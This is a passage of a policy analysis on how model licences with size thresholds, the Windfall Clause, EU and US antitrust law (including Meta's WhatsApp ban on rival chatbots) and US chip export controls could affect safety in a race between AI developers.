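*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that players who had fallen behind in a race game chose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead chose it less. The experiment paired up more than 300 people for a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied.

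The experiment's evidence on race position is weak. The researchers had planned to test whether people behaved more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60 percent, and they found no difference. They looked at race position afterward, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of their analysis. There was much clearer evidence that people played unsafely after their opponent had done so. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

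Narrowing the gap between two AI companies may calm the one behind and alarm the one ahead. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close they already are. A developer with no realistic chance of winning has little reason to gamble, so bringing it within reach of the lead may start a contest that wouldn't otherwise have happened. When two leading developers are almost level and distrust each other, narrowing the gap seems more likely to raise the danger than to lower it.

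Apart from any effect on racing, a narrower gap between open-weight and closed models gives defenders less time to prepare. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 but had shrunk to 4 to 7 months in July 2026. A company-size threshold in a license doesn't lengthen it, because attackers can download the weights as soon as everyone else.

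### What a license would need in order to slow a race

In the illustration, a company would give up no more capability for a license than the licensed model adds over its next best option. The large company with a free substitute at 85 would accept conditions that lowered its capability by up to 5 points, while the frontier developer would accept none. To slow the leaders, a license would have to cover a model that they want and can't closely match.

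Only a model that is clearly ahead of all the others fits that description, and its developer would have to publish the weights. Anyone could then download them, including people who ignore licenses. A developer that wanted to impose safety conditions would do better to keep the weights private and sell access, since it could then cut off customers who broke the rules. A rival whose own model was nearly as good could still refuse the conditions and carry on.

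The license would also need a safety condition, because a fee that is the same for careful and reckless companies does not reward caution. A useful condition might require outside tests before a licensee trains a more capable model, or a pause if those tests reveal a serious danger.

Someone would have to check that licensees complied. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed and an unsafe team earns nothing in a round if somebody catches it. Suppose two teams compete and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, each gets half the market. A team that switches to unsafe work gets 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent, unless it is caught. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize, cheating stops paying when the chance of getting caught, p, is high enough that:

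0.6 × (1 − p) < 0.5, or p > 1/6

That is about 17 percent per round. Inspections could achieve this if the licensee had agreed to them. With published weights and no inspections, a licensor would probably be much less likely to notice unsafe work inside another company.

### Zhipu's security review

GLM-5.3's license comes closest to these requirements, because it requires very large hosts to pass a security review. The danger that seems to have prompted the review is real. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI also found that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

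The leading AI companies don't need GLM-5.3. Closed models were six to seven months ahead of it on hacking, and a host that dislikes Zhipu's review can offer GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT License. Zhipu is also in a weak position to make demands. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, and the companies it would review are about a hundred times its size or more.

The review is also poorly suited to slowing a race because it covers hosting rather than training. A host could pass by showing that it screens customers and blocks attacks, then train its own next model as fast as before. At best, the review makes misuse through the largest clouds harder.

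### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer would promise to donate a large share of its profits to good causes if AI ever made those profits extraordinarily large. Developers would sign it without licensing anything from each other. The original aim was to spread the benefits of AI fairly.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the promise to the race in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that it could also make the race safer. When the winner gives away part of the prize, the difference between winning and losing shrinks, so the teams have less reason to cut corners. If the winner donates a share τ, the teams behave as if their enmity were multiplied by:

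(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

The value d measures how little the teams like the causes that receive the money. It is 0 if donating the money is as good to them as keeping it, and 1 if donating it is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier race, the lead was 0.2, enmity was 0.5, and the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If the winner of that race gives away half of the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28, the leader's safety level rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent. A pledge to give away about 65 percent of the prize would make total safety the leader's best choice.

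The teams might well agree to this. The pledge makes winning worth less to them, but it also lowers the risk of a disaster that would leave them with nothing, so they often gain overall. Bova and colleagues find that teams gain most when the race is most dangerous. The pledge could be written to take effect only if every competitor joins, so that no company is bound alone. Developers negotiating such a pledge would also have to comply with antitrust law.

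A Windfall Clause would work much less well as a term in a model license, because it would bind only the companies that used the model. A leader with a better model could keep its entire windfall. Moonshot's revenue share has the same limitation.

Even as a separate pact, the Windfall Clause depends on developers racing for something they can share. Profits are easy to divide, but a government that wants a military advantage over another country would care much less about donations. A company would also have to keep its promise when it had the most to gain by breaking it. As O'Keefe and colleagues recognized, a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

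## How does antitrust law compare?

A cloud company could ask a court or regulator to strike down Moonshot's license terms as anticompetitive. It would probably lose, because antitrust law lets most companies choose whom they deal with. The law is stricter with dominant companies and with competitors that act together. Governments can also use antitrust law to open the largest companies' products to rivals, which no model license can do.

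### The right to refuse a rival in the United States

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bars companies from using improper means to gain or keep a monopoly. Anyone challenging a single developer's threshold would therefore have to show that the developer had a monopoly or was close to getting one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 competes with many other models, open and closed, so a case against Moonshot would almost certainly fail at this step.

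Even a monopolist can usually refuse to deal with its rivals. The best-known exception comes from Aspen Skiing (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands, because the larger company had turned down profitable sales, apparently to hurt its rival.

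The Court has kept that exception narrow. In Trinko (2004), it rejected a claim that Verizon had given competitors poor access to its local telephone network. Verizon had shared the network only because a telecommunications law forced it to. The Court placed Aspen Skiing "at or near the outer boundary" of what Section 2 covers, and warned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building valuable things.

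FTC v. Qualcomm (2020) is closer to model licensing. Qualcomm makes phone chips and owns patents on essential parts of mobile technology. It licensed the patents to phone makers but refused to license them to rival chipmakers. A federal appeals court held that antitrust law allowed this, because a company has to deal with a rival only if:

1. it ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement with that rival
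2. its only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now and earn more later by excluding competition
3. it already sells the same product to similar customers.

Suppose K3 were so far ahead of other models that Moonshot had a monopoly. Amazon could point out that it had been free to host Kimi K2.5, and that Moonshot then demanded a share of revenue for K3. But Moonshot never withdrew K2.5, and wanting to be paid is an obvious motive besides excluding Amazon.

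Meta's terms look harsher, because Meta can turn away a large company, even one that offers to pay. In 2023 the Llama 2 clause seemed to cover Snapchat, a much smaller rival of Facebook and Instagram. Snapchat would still have had a weak antitrust case, because Meta was not ending an earlier Llama deal with it and Llama 2 was far from a monopoly.

### When Europe makes a dominant company share

European Union law more readily forces dominant companies to share. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and refusing to supply a rival can be an abuse.

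In Magill (1995), three broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom each sold their own weekly television guide and used copyright to stop a magazine from printing a combined one. The EU's highest court upheld an order to license the listings. Viewers wanted a combined guide, the broadcasters didn't offer one, and nobody could make one without their listings.

IMS Health (2004) concerned a map that drug companies used to compare sales across 1,860 areas of Germany. The court explained when refusing to license a copyright is an abuse. The rival must be unable to compete without the material, and the refusal must block a new product that customers want, have no objective justification and eliminate all competition in a market.

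Three years later, the EU's second-highest court applied these conditions more loosely to Microsoft, which had withheld the technical information that rival server software needed to work well with Windows. The court accepted that limiting technical development can be enough, even if nobody can name a particular new product that the refusal blocked.

The most important recent case involves an app for finding charging stations. In 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make its app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, and Google refused. Italy fined Google more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that Google could not defend itself by arguing that Enel X could manage without Android Auto. Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities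 Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* explains that a dominant company loses this defense once it opens its platform to other developers. Regulators must still show that the refusal could harm competition. The company can refuse for good security or technical reasons, and it can charge for the work. Its price should reflect the actual cost plus a reasonable profit, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025).

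None of this threatens Moonshot now, because it isn't dominant in Europe and cloud companies have other strong models to offer. If one open-weight model became dominant, the Android Auto ruling might apply, because the developer would have published the model for others to build on. Article 102 also restricts dominant companies from giving equivalent customers different terms if this puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A threshold clause does this when it requires a large host to pay for a model that a small one can use for free, so a dominant developer would have to justify the difference.

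### When several developers exclude the same companies

Developers take a much greater legal risk if they agree on a threshold than if each sets its own. Suppose Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu promised each other not to license their best models to Google. Each could lawfully have refused on its own, and Google could then have gone to one of the others, but the agreement removes those alternatives.

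In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers such agreements, which lawyers call group boycotts. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), a court may condemn a boycott without studying its effects in detail if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that wins such a case can collect three times its losses. Article 101 of the EU treaty similarly bans agreements that restrict competition.

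Similar clauses alone don't prove an agreement. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all single out companies that sell model access and count revenue over twelve months, but anyone can read a published license and copy it. Google would need further evidence, such as messages between the developers about whom to exclude. If the developers had instead agreed to demand the same 30 percent, that would normally be price fixing, even if they excluded nobody.

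Competitors can sometimes license their work together. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that a license through which thousands of composers sold their music rights as a package was not automatically illegal. Negotiating with each composer would have been impractical, and the composers could still make their own deals. Model developers would have a weaker argument, because Amazon can easily negotiate with a handful of companies one at a time.

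A safety motive might not make a boycott legal either. In National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem and told the engineers to take it to Congress. Developers who jointly withheld models from a reckless rival could point to a specific danger instead of to competition in general, but they would still run less legal risk by publishing a standard that any company could meet.

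### The Digital Markets Act also counts users

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) singles out large companies much as Llama's license does, but it applies whether or not they accept it. The law gives extra duties to "gatekeepers", and it presumes that a company is one if it meets all of these tests:

- It earned at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the past three years, or had an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
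- It offers the same "core platform service" in at least three EU countries.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the past three years.

Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population. A company that meets the tests can still try to show that it isn't a gatekeeper, and the European Commission can designate a smaller company as a gatekeeper after an investigation.

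The DMA's list of core platform services includes search engines, operating systems, messaging apps, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not language models. A developer with an outstanding model but no popular service of its own would fall outside the DMA, just as it would fall below Llama's threshold.

Meta's license counts a company's users at a single date, while the DMA allows for later changes. A company that reaches the thresholds must notify the Commission, which also reviews existing gatekeepers at least every three years.

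The Commission can use the DMA to open up a gatekeeper's own products. On July 16, 2026, it ordered Google to give competing AI assistants equal access to features of Android devices, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Google must carry out most of the measures by August 1, 2027. Moonshot could refuse to let Google sell K3, but it couldn't make Google open Android to a Kimi assistant.

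A license is also more flexible because Moonshot can put almost any condition on its own model, while under the DMA the Commission can enforce only the duties listed there. Meta, for example, is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp and has to open it to rival messaging services. But Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* points out that this duty doesn't cover AI assistants that use WhatsApp's system for businesses. When Meta banned those assistants, the Commission had to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

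### WhatsApp shuts out rival chatbots

Until January 2026, people could chat with ChatGPT and other AI assistants inside WhatsApp. The assistants used the same connection that lets an airline or a hotel message its customers. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms for that connection to bar "AI Providers" from using it to offer an assistant if AI was the "primary" function rather than an incidental one. A hotel could still use AI to take bookings, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. According to the text that 9to5Mac published, Meta would decide "in its sole discretion" whether AI was the primary function.

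The ban took effect immediately for newcomers and on January 15, 2026, for assistants already on WhatsApp. After that, only Meta's own assistant remained. The ban works like a competitor clause with no size threshold, since it excludes a small startup like Luzia as well as OpenAI.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case on November 25 and ordered Meta to suspend them on December 24. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025), the ban could do irreparable harm to competition before the investigation ended. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots had strained systems it hadn't designed for them, as Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) reported.

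Meta then let rival assistants back in, but for a fee. It began charging in Italy in February 2026 and in most of the rest of Europe in March. Sarram (2025), in *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026*, puts the fee at roughly 6 to 15 US cents per message, depending on the country. For someone who gets 20 replies a day, the assistant's maker would owe each month:

20 × 30 × $0.06 = $36, up to 20 × 30 × $0.15 = $90

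A standard ChatGPT subscription costs about $20 a month, and many people use the free version. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban.

On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Because the order is temporary, the Commission had to show only that Meta appeared to be breaking the law and that waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its yearly revenue.

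Meta objected that the order helped "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The complaint has some force, because since October 1, 2026, Meta has charged businesses in general for the kind of reply that AI assistants can send to Europeans for free. A fee with a size threshold could have treated OpenAI and a ten-person startup differently. The Commission instead restored the old terms for everyone, which was quicker and avoided having to work out a fair price.

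### Where the case stands

Rival assistants can now use WhatsApp for free in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, updated on October 15, 2026, also makes access free in Türkiye. Meta allows rivals in Brazil but still charges them. It still bans them everywhere else, including the United States.

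Meta challenged the Commission's order at the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. As of early December, neither that appeal nor the Commission's main investigation appears to have produced a decision.

Meta has some reason for optimism. In 2001 the Commission issued a temporary order against IMS Health over the same map of Germany. The court suspended the order within months, partly because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning, and the Commission later withdrew it.

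But the Commission seems to have a better case this time. Steptoe explains that regulators can more easily prove an abuse when a company withdraws access it had already granted. Meta had also built the connection for outsiders, so the Android Auto ruling probably helps the Commission. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta could still persuade the court that the harm wasn't urgent, since ChatGPT had a reported 800 million weekly users shortly before the ban.

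An American court would be less likely to help the excluded assistants. Meta ended a voluntary arrangement, as the ski company in Aspen had. But under the Qualcomm test the arrangement must also have been profitable, and Meta had let the assistants use the connection for free. If a court believed that Meta was concerned about overloaded systems, Meta would also have had a purpose other than excluding competitors.

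### Which tool is faster, and which reaches further?

| | Size-based license | Digital Markets Act | EU antitrust order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that use the model | Gatekeepers in the EU | Dominant companies in the EU |
| What the enforcer must show | The company's size, its use of the model and usually its consent | Gatekeeper status and a breach of a listed duty | Dominance and abuse, at first sight for a temporary order |
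| What it can achieve | Payment, or loss of the right to use the model | Access to the gatekeeper's platform, fines | Access to the company's product, fines |
| Recent example | Amazon offered K3 about eight weeks after the weights came out | More than a year for Google to make most of the changes to Android | Six months from opening the WhatsApp case to the order |

A license can work faster than a regulator because it applies as soon as the model comes out, and the two sides can settle in private. But that speed depends on the large company cooperating. If Amazon had refused to pay, Moonshot might have spent years in court.

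Antitrust cases are usually much slower than the WhatsApp case. Sun Microsystems complained to the Commission about Microsoft in 1998, the Commission decided the case in 2004, and the court upheld most of that decision in 2007. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won remedies in September 2025, including a ban on exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app. An AI model released when the Google case began would have been far out of date by the time the government won those remedies.

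Temporary orders exist to avoid this problem, but the Commission has used them only twice since it got its current powers in 2004. Italy issued its order 29 days after widening its case, while the Commission took 187 days from opening its own, about as long as the time between Moonshot's releases of K2.5 and K3. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* explains that the Commission must follow largely the same steps as in a full case, including giving the company access to the file and an oral hearing. Courts can also suspend a fast order, as a federal court in Brazil did shortly after the country's competition authority issued one in January 2026.

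Regulators can gather evidence much more easily than a licensor can. They can demand internal documents and fine a company that withholds them, whereas Moonshot can't inspect the accounts of a host that has never signed an agreement with it. But regulators also have more to prove in an antitrust case, where defining the market and showing dominance can take years. The DMA avoids much of that work by using counts of users and revenue instead, as a license does.

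Neither kind of law gives regulators an easy way to weaken a company just because it leads in AI. A developer can lawfully win a large lead by building a better model. The Commission could order Meta to let ChatGPT back into WhatsApp because Meta was dominant in messaging, and it didn't need to judge the quality of Meta's AI.

### Would more competition calm the race?

Antitrust enforcement could intensify the race by keeping more companies in it. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said about 6,700 AI startups in Europe could benefit from the WhatsApp order. New rivals are normally good for customers, but they also give companies a reason to release products sooner. In some race models, adding competitors makes a disaster more likely.

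Most of those startups, however, aren't competing to train the most powerful models. A company can build an assistant on a model that it rents from OpenAI or downloads from Moonshot. For such companies, access to WhatsApp mainly affects who reaches customers. It could still contribute to the race indirectly, because a company with a successful assistant pays the developer whose model it rents, and that developer can spend the money on its next training run.

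Antitrust could also make the race less intense by reducing the value of coming first. Ribera worried that the market for assistants might "tip", meaning that one company would gain so many users that rivals could no longer catch up. A developer that expects this has a strong reason to hurry. If it trusts regulators to keep the market open, it has less to lose by launching three months later and using the time for testing. The Windfall Clause relies on a similar effect, since it reduces how much the winner gains.

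This works only if developers expect regulators to act in time, and the long history of technology cases gives them little reason to. It also won't slow down a developer that is racing for something other than customers. If a company thinks the first superhuman AI will bring enormous power, the prospect of access to WhatsApp won't persuade it to slow down.

Antitrust law probably affects the race more by limiting agreements between competitors. Any developer that wants the slowdown Dario Amodei called for can lawfully pause alone. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, a customer could sue them for jointly holding back products. The companies could argue that the delay prevented a catastrophe, but after the engineers' case they couldn't count on a court to accept that.

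The companies would have safer options. Sharing information about dangerous model behavior carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, as long as they don't also share business plans. They could ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, though its answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. They could also jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown, since US law generally protects companies that lobby together. If Congress did require one, a company that delayed a model to comply wouldn't be taking part in a boycott.

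## How do export controls compare?

Export controls can keep a developer from getting the chips it needs to train its next model, which no model license can do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. On November 19, 2026, it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and Moonshot has already given up one large rental deal.

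Export controls slow down companies that are behind in the AI race, while American leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic can still buy all the chips they can afford. The controls also do little to restrict weights that anyone can download. But the Kimi K3 license requires large hosts to sign a contract with Moonshot, a Chinese company, and the US government can block a contract much more easily than a download.

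### Chips and named companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. Export licenses are government permits, unlike the licenses that developers attach to models. BIS can also control sales between two foreign countries if the product depends on American technology, as nearly all advanced AI chips do.

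US policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to China |
| November 2023 | They also need one to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires licenses for chips worldwide and for some model weights |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
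| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of some chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers |

The 2023 requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore can't receive the chips without a license. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

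The January 2026 change covered chips such as Nvidia's H200, for which BIS had previously presumed it would deny licenses to export to China (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

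BIS can also target specific companies by putting them on its Entity List. Exporters then need a license to send them American technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and has released several strong models since then, including GLM-5.3. The listing doesn't stop American companies from downloading Zhipu's models.

### The control on weights that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, was the US government's main attempt to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that even one theft could be disastrous, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

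The rule required companies to get an export license before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about five times the earlier estimate of the training compute for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. BIS would normally refuse the license, but it made an exception for companies based in 18 friendly places, such as Japan and Germany, if they protected the weights well enough. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

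BIS exempted all published weights for three reasons. It knew of no open-weight model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks.

Threshold licenses might have complicated this exemption for published models. Under the export rules, something counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. K3's license lets people share the weights, so K3 would probably have qualified. Llama 4 is a harder case, because Meta doesn't license its multimodal models to people who live in the European Union.

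BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal a model when a better one was free to download. Each strong open release would therefore have narrowed the control. If the rule had still applied in July 2026, K3's Chinese developer would have loosened it by releasing the model, because that would have exempted every closed American model less capable than K3.

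The rule placed no new limits on people who used a closed model through an account, so it would not have stopped distillation. It is uncertain whether existing law lets the government impose such limits. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that neither export law nor sanctions law squarely supports a US directive on access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

Companies never had to comply with the export control on model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

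### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they couldn't buy. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal analysis by the law firm Wiley. An Indonesian company could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to Moonshot.

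The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

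According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

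A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

That is enough to serve a moderate number of customers. One of Google's setups for K3 uses 16 B200 chips, so 333 chips could run about 20 copies of the model. Training a large model would take much longer. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed, a training run the size of the estimate for Qwen3.8-Max would take:

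2 × 10²⁵ / (333 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds

That is more than a year, by which time the model would be out of date.

The threshold is also low compared with earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule treated up to 26.9 million TPP per year for each buyer outside China as a low amount that posed no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The rule would also have let an approved data center company install about 4.3 billion TPP in one country by the end of 2026, or 356 times the new threshold. BIS expected even this amount to be about a year behind what the most advanced models would need.

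A Chinese developer can't easily avoid the threshold by splitting its work between sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A developer could still rent 300 chips at each of several unconnected sites to serve customers, but a training run needs chips that work closely together.

BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it considers those countries likely routes to China. American companies that build data centers there are generally exempt but must report their shipments. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

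The export rule avoids some of the main weaknesses of a model license. A license may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never accepted its terms, but the export rule applies to whoever holds the chip, even if they had no part in the original sale. It also applies if a data center imports chips for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese company. A company that breaks export law risks criminal penalties, while a host that ignores K3's license risks a civil lawsuit that Moonshot might lose.

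But the rule depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese developer might rent chips through a foreign company that hides who the real customer is, much as some developers allegedly used fake accounts to access Claude.

### The first effects

The clearest effect so far came within days, when Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a data center in Indonesia (The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, $150 million would pay for about 3,400 chips for a year, roughly ten times the threshold. Even if the deal ran for three years, it would have covered about 1,100 chips at a time, more than three times the threshold.

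Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses access to these chips. That is a forecast. On December 5 the rule was only 16 days old, so it was too early to tell whether a lost contract would delay a model.

If the forecast is right, the effect on the competitive gap would be substantial. Suppose each new Kimi model is two months behind the leaders when it comes out, which is about how far behind K3.1 Pro was. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release:

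| Time between releases | Lag at release | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 14 months | 8 months |

The average lag would grow by three months. The true effect could be larger, because a chip shortage might also make each new model weaker. It could be smaller if Moonshot released modest upgrades between new models, as it did with K3.1 Pro.

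Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, has also reportedly fallen behind schedule with its next model, GLM-5.5. Part of the reason is that American developers' safeguards have made distillation harder. Anthropic and other closed developers can tighten these safeguards without help from BIS, and the safeguards would slow Zhipu even if it had all the chips it wanted.

The two causes could reinforce each other. A developer that can't learn from Claude's answers needs more computing power to reach the same ability, and the chip rule makes that power harder to get. Their interaction will also make it hard to tell how much each contributed to later delays.

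### Ways around the controls

*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported on November 6, before the new rule, that Moonshot wanted to use Nvidia chips in Europe remotely, which US law did not then restrict. The new rule also applies in Europe, but a European cloud company that already owns the chips might argue that BIS has no authority over whom it rents them to. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about existing data centers "contestable".

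Chinese companies can also use Chinese chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone who used certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. That may deter a cloud company in Malaysia or Germany, but BIS can do little about a data center in Beijing. As Huawei's chips improve, a developer loses less when it can't get Nvidia's, so Chinese chips limit the controls in the same way that a free substitute limits a model license.

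Smuggling is another way around the controls. In early 2025, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang, who was again Nvidia's chief executive, testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

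Export controls with gaps didn't stop Moonshot from nearly catching up with the American leaders. It built K3, which is within a few points of their models, almost four years after the first restrictions. Throughout that time, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad, and from January 2026 they could also apply for H200s. K3 is often the first argument made against the controls, but it is weaker evidence about tighter ones, and nobody knows how good it would have been with unlimited chips.

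### Would a wider gap calm the race?

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions and still win. If the race is between the United States and China, export controls that slow Chinese developers should therefore make the race safer. Moonshot's license has no comparable effect, because the leaders don't need K3.

However, the leader's safety level in that model is its lead divided by the teams' enmity, and export controls may increase both. Suppose a control raises the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the resulting hostility raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75:

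0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 before, and 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 after

The leader is then no more careful than before. The numbers are invented, but the control makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than the hostility does.

The race between American companies would continue in any case. Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, and the rule doesn't affect their supply of chips. It might give them more money for the race, since fewer cheap Chinese models would put less pressure on their prices. They would have more time to work on safety only if they chose to use their extra lead over Chinese companies that way.

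### A contract is easier to block than a download

The US government has several ways to restrict Chinese models inside the United States, but published weights are hard to restrict. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban their use. The main law behind US sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets the president block dealings with foreigners in an emergency, but it exempts the exchange of information, such as books and films. Harrell suggests that downloading a model could count as an exempt exchange of information.

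No court has settled this. The government could argue that weights are a working product, more like a machine than a book. But an American host that downloads a Chinese model under the MIT License has at least a plausible defense, because it signs no contract with the developer and pays it nothing.

A large host of K3 has a much weaker defense, because it needs an agreement with Moonshot. The government could stop such a deal in at least two ways:

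- **Transaction rules.** The Commerce Department can block dealings in information and communications technology with companies tied to "foreign adversaries", including China, if it finds a national security risk. It has rarely used this power.
- **Sanctions.** The Treasury Department can put Moonshot on a list of companies that Americans may not do business with. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and Moonshot's share of a host's revenue would seem to qualify.

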